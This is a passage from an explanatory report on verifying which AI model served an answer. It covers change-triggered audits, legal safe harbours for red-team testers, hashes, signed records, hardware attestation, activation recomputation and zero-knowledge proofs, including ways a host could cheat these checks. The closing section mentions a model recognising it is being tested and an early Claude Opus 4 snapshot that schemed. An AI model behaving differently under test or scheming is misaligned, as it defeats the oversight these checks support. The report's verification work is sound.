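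Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because the triggers would raise costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make undisclosed changes. They point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to disclose certain changes and retest. Those industries change their products far less often than AI companies do, so the precedent supports the component log better than it supports frequent full evaluations.

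### New audits when the model changes

Facchini proposes that organisations repeat their audits when a model changes rather than at fixed intervals. A retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint would trigger a new audit. Part of this is easy to automate with OpenAI's models, because the API's model list can include a shutdown date that a customer's software can check every day.

The cost depends on how quickly an organisation adopts new models. Google released four generally available Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026. A company that moved to each one would have needed four audits in fifteen weeks, compared with one a year under New York's rule. It could save money by skipping releases, but only while Google kept the older model available. With 60 days' notice from Anthropic, a company would have to choose a replacement, audit it and switch in that time. With no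 notice, it would have to suspend the tool or use an unaudited model.

A combined rule would also catch unannounced changes. Organisations would repeat the full audit after any announced replacement and once a year in any case, and would regularly run a short version to look for other changes. The short version could use a few hundred requests, so the full audits would account for most of the cost.

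Facchini's proposal also depends on providers accepting duties that they currently avoid in their contracts. A law that made only the employer responsible would hold it liable for changes it could neither prevent nor see. Facchini would instead make the provider responsible for the model and its name, and the organisation using the model responsible for relying on an old audit.

### Legal protection for testers

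Abraham and Bucknall propose dealing with restrictive contracts through a safe harbour, a legal rule protecting people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. An earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), asks developers to protect good-faith safety researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Protection from suspensions matters because a provider can stop a test within minutes by closing an account, without going to court.

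Signatories to the Code of Practice already promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators to whom they give access, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. But companies choose these evaluators, and the promise doesn't cover an uninvited researcher with an ordinary account.

A broader safe harbour would attract people who only claim to be researchers. Someone collecting dangerous instructions, or answers to train a rival model, could call it an audit. Requiring researchers to register would make this harder, but would also exclude people who notice a fault by accident and want to investigate it. A rule could protect unregistered testers who use harmless prompts but require registration for weapons or hacking tests, where a false claim could do the most damage.

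Excluding commercial work would remove some useful testers. Suzuki and Mercor both have commercial interests, but their measurements revealed differences that the providers hadn't published. Requiring testers to disclose their commercial interests and describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them would protect readers without excluding these testers. The duty to notify the provider should begin only after testers have collected the answers, because a provider notified earlier could recognise their requests and treat them differently.

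## Technical proof of which model answered

Contracts and disclosure laws still leave outsiders relying on the provider's word about what it runs. Several technical methods could replace part of that trust with evidence, ranging from labels that need almost no extra computing to cryptographic proofs that take dozens of times as much computing as the answer itself. Nearly all of them need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one method, model equality testing, that a customer can use alone to check a model's identity. It requires a trusted copy of the model.

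### Content hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A 64-character code can therefore identify a file of several hundred gigabytes.

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the host Replicate names each deployment with a hash of its contents, and customers can still send requests to old deployments. They write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. This is true only if Replicate runs the deployment that the hash identifies, which customers can't tell from the text they get back. A host could return another model's answer under the right hash, by mistake or on purpose.

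A hash of a model's weights reveals practically nothing about them, so developers of closed models could publish one too. Outsiders couldn't compute it themselves, but they would see if it changed. If OpenAI had published a hash with every GPT-4.1 answer, Facchini would at least have known whether OpenAI claimed to be running the same weights in 2025 and 2026.

A hash can detect changes only in the data it is computed from. A hash of the weights stays the same when the provider edits the system prompt, and a hash of a whole deployment stays the same when the provider changes a filter or router outside that deployment.

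### A signed record for each answer

A provider could attach a signed record of the rest of the serving stack to every answer. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The entries below are invented examples of what such a record might contain.

| Field | Example entry | Question it would settle |
|---|---|---|
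| Request and answer | Hashes of both texts | Does the record belong to this answer? |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Did the answer come before or after a known change? |
| Weights | Hash 7c1e…90 | Does the provider claim to have used the weights in the safety report? |
| Precision | 8-bit | Did the provider quantize the model? |
| System prompt | Hash 02ab…5f | Have the hidden instructions changed since the last test? |
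| Safety classifiers | Cybersecurity 14, biology 9 | Which versions of the filters were active? |
| Routing | Requested model, no fallback | Did another model write any of the answer? |
| Serving software and chip | Build 5521, TPU | Did a fault begin with a software release? |
| Signature | Code made with the provider's key | Did the provider issue this record, and is it unaltered? |

The provider would have to add a secret random number to the system prompt before hashing it. Otherwise outsiders could hash their guesses at a short prompt until one matched.

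*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that a signed receipt is only the word of the provider, whom customers suspect of cheating. The signature proves who issued the receipt, not that it is true. But receipts could still help, because many of the problems with hosted models have come from accidents and undisclosed changes rather than lies. If receipts had recorded the serving configuration, Claude users who got bad answers in August 2025 could have compared them and noticed that many of those answers came from the long-context servers. Signing would also make lying riskier, because a company couldn't disown a false receipt if an employee or a regulator later exposed it.

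Signing takes very little computing time, but providers have better reason to worry about what the records would disclose. Competitors could count how often a company tests new versions, and people probing a filter would learn when it changed. The record could give the filter's version without showing whether the filter was triggered.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation moves the job of making the statement from the provider to the chip. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the owner of the server isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In the design that Cai and colleagues describe, it works like this:

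1. The processor starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, inside protected memory. A compatible graphics processor protects its own memory and encrypts its connection to the main processor.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the core of its operating system. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The measured core checks the rest of the disk, including the program that runs the language model, so that a change to any of it would be noticed.
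4. That program hashes the model's weights and checks that the same name always goes with the same hash.
5. The program creates its own encryption keys. Users connect with them directly, which keeps the provider from intercepting the traffic.
6. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements. The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the published program.

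The program has to be open source so that users know what code the measurement represents, but the weights can stay secret. Users of a closed model can confirm that the model's name still refers to the same weights file. To link that file to a safety report, the developer or an outside tester would also have to record the file's hash during the tests.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost in speed with Llama 3 8B, a small model, on one Nvidia H100.

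| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

When the server handled 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a provider works, it produced only 3% fewer tokens. The first token came 11 milliseconds later, a delay too short for a person to notice. The largest models run on dozens of chips, and protecting the traffic between those chips could slow the models more than this test suggests.

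Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against a provider that swaps models, and see adoption by providers as the main obstacle. Song notes that users still have to trust the chip maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. The provider also has physical access to the machine, so it can try attacks that a remote hacker can't. Song adds that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has served Claude on TPUs, so it couldn't have attested those answers this way.

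Attestation can cover filters, routing and the system prompt if the provider runs or loads them inside the protected environment and includes them in the measurements. It doesn't reveal bugs. If Anthropic had attested the TPU software that sometimes dropped Claude's most likely token, the attestation report would have correctly identified the software without showing that it was faulty.

### Recomputing part of the work

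A verifier who has the weights can rerun the model on a finished answer and check whether the results agree. This is faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. An exact comparison would fail even for the same model, since rounding differs between chips and batch sizes, so the verifier needs a test that allows for rounding differences but still detects a different model.

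*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Rounding errors mostly disturb small activations and leave large ones nearly unchanged, so the provider saves only the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer, once every 32 tokens, and packs each set into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these values and compares their exponents (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) and then their digits. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much.

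| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on other chips or with other attention software | At most 28 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing how large the numerical differences were, so it could make errors on new data. They also report that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model are hard to tell apart unless the provider and the verifier use the same hardware and software. Small edits to a prompt and light fine-tuning are hard to detect too.

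*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the method's use in practice, in a project that trained a model partly on computers its organisers didn't control. Validators checked the work up to 100 times faster than the other machines had produced it. They could check a random selection of batches, and machines that failed lost rewards. The machines' owners couldn't predict which batches validators would choose, so cheating on any batch was risky.

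TOPLOC can't show that the named model chose the words. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, run the expensive model over it once, and submit the activations from that run. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close this gap by checking the random choices as well. Their method suits software that picks each token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, so only rounding can make them choose differently. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the tokens differ, the verifier computes how far the provider's choice fell short:

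$$\delta=(\ell_v+T g_v)-(\ell_p+T g_p)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its noise and $T$ is the temperature. The letter $v$ marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and $p$ marks the one the provider returned. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the score and noise of the verifier's token add up to 5.30. If the provider's token totals 5.28, the gap is 0.02, which rounding can easily explain. If it totals 2.10, the gap is 3.20, which suggests that the provider ran something else. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens because one token is rarely enough to decide.

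With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. They needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's stored record of earlier text was compressed to 8 bits. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest answers came from several types of chip. A second method, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

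DiFR and TOPLOC require the verifier to have the model's weights, so the public can use them only for open-weight models. Customers of those models can already run DiFR at temperature zero, where they don't need to share a random seed with the host. A dishonest host could defeat that check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero. A developer that keeps its weights private can still use both methods on its own servers, and checking the random choices there might have caught Claude's sampling bug.

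These checks cover the weights, the numerical precision and all the text the model read, including a hidden system prompt if the verifier knows what it should be. An answer from a substitute model would fail them. They don't cover filters, because a blocked answer leaves no text to recompute and an answer that passes the filter is unchanged.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't require the provider to share the weights. The client reruns selected blocks of a proprietary model's computation inside a trusted execution environment, which protects the weights, and compares the results with those the provider recorded, allowing for rounding differences. This again requires the client to trust the chip maker.

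### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let anyone check that an answer came from a particular model, without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that binds the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then proves that a model with those weights produced that text from that prompt.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two matrices gives a third:

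$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies each side by them instead of repeating the full multiplication. The right side gives 63 and 143. On the left, the second matrix gives 17 and 23, and the first matrix turns these into 63 and 143 as well. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would have given 145 instead of 143. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

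The provider must commit to its result before it learns the random numbers. If it knew they would be 1 and 2, it could replace 43 and 50 with 45 and 49 and still pass the check. Real proof systems apply related checks to every step of the model and use further cryptography so that the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

These checks need exact arithmetic, and ordinary serving software rounds differently from run to run. Most systems therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, with fixed rules for every rounding step, and the provider has to serve that version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents an integer version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, but the most likely next token differed between the two at 13.7% of positions in ordinary text. A safety report on the original wouldn't necessarily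 apply to the integer version, so the developer would have to repeat the tests.

Anthropic published a system called FlashProve in November 2026 and demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than Claude. The table is based on Solberg's comparison of the two systems. Although FlashProve is a competitor, Solberg credits it with several advantages.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion weights, 16.15 billion used per token) |
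| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What one proof covers | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point | One token by default |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a text of 4,096 tokens, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Its proofs generally take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server needs to read the text. These times are still a large improvement on zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Solberg calculates that zkLLM needs 40 to 64 times as much time per weight and token as Sable.

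Proving every answer at that price would be impractical for a large provider, but an auditor needs to check only a sample. Suppose a host secretly sends 10% of its requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who demands proofs for 44 randomly chosen answers has a 99% chance of picking at least one substituted answer ($1-0.9^{44}$), for which the host won't be able to produce a valid proof. At Solberg's prices, 44 proofs of 4,096 tokens cost less than $3, though the cost would be much higher for a frontier model. Sable also suits only open-weight models at present, because about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

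Providers can also reduce the work of proving each answer by proving only part of it. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the activations at the boundaries between a model's layers, then proves only a sample of the layers. The researchers tried this on models as large as Llama 2 70B.

Song's design also proves random samples of the computation, but it works with the ordinary rounded arithmetic that providers use. If half of the computation is wrong, each sample has an even chance of landing on a wrong part, and 105 samples all miss with a probability of $2^{-105}$. Song requires a probability this small because a cheating provider could retry up to $2^{64}$ times to get a favorable sample. Three kinds of check need 105 samples each, or 315 in total. With these settings, a provider could fake just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit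 to 10% takes 2,073 samples in total and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song has produced full proofs only for small models, and one for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. The argument that this version hides everything it should is incomplete.

Song's proofs would cover the weights, the hidden system prompt, the hidden reasoning and the random choices. They leave out safety classifiers that run separately, although a provider could commit to a classifier as a separate model and prove its decisions too. If a router sent a request to a cheaper model, the provider couldn't prove that the advertised model had answered.

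According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. The company limits texts to 16,000 tokens for now, uses integer arithmetic for the matrix multiplications, and describes its speed figures as alpha results from a single H100.

### Why a verified model can still be unsafe

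The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have passed every one of these checks, because OpenAI served the model it meant to serve and the fault was in that model's weights. The checks can prove which model produced an answer, but they can't establish whether that model is safe.

Such a proof can establish that a safety report applies to the served system, but any gaps in the report remain. If a developer never tested for sycophancy, proving that the served model is the tested one provides no information about its sycophancy. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests, because a model such as Claude Mythos 5.2 may recognise that it is being tested.

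A failed match isn't evidence of danger either, because correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes its hash as completely as removing a safety instruction would. Apollo Research warned Anthropic about an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. A published hash could have confirmed that customers later received a different model, but somebody would have had to run the tests again to learn whether that model still schemed.
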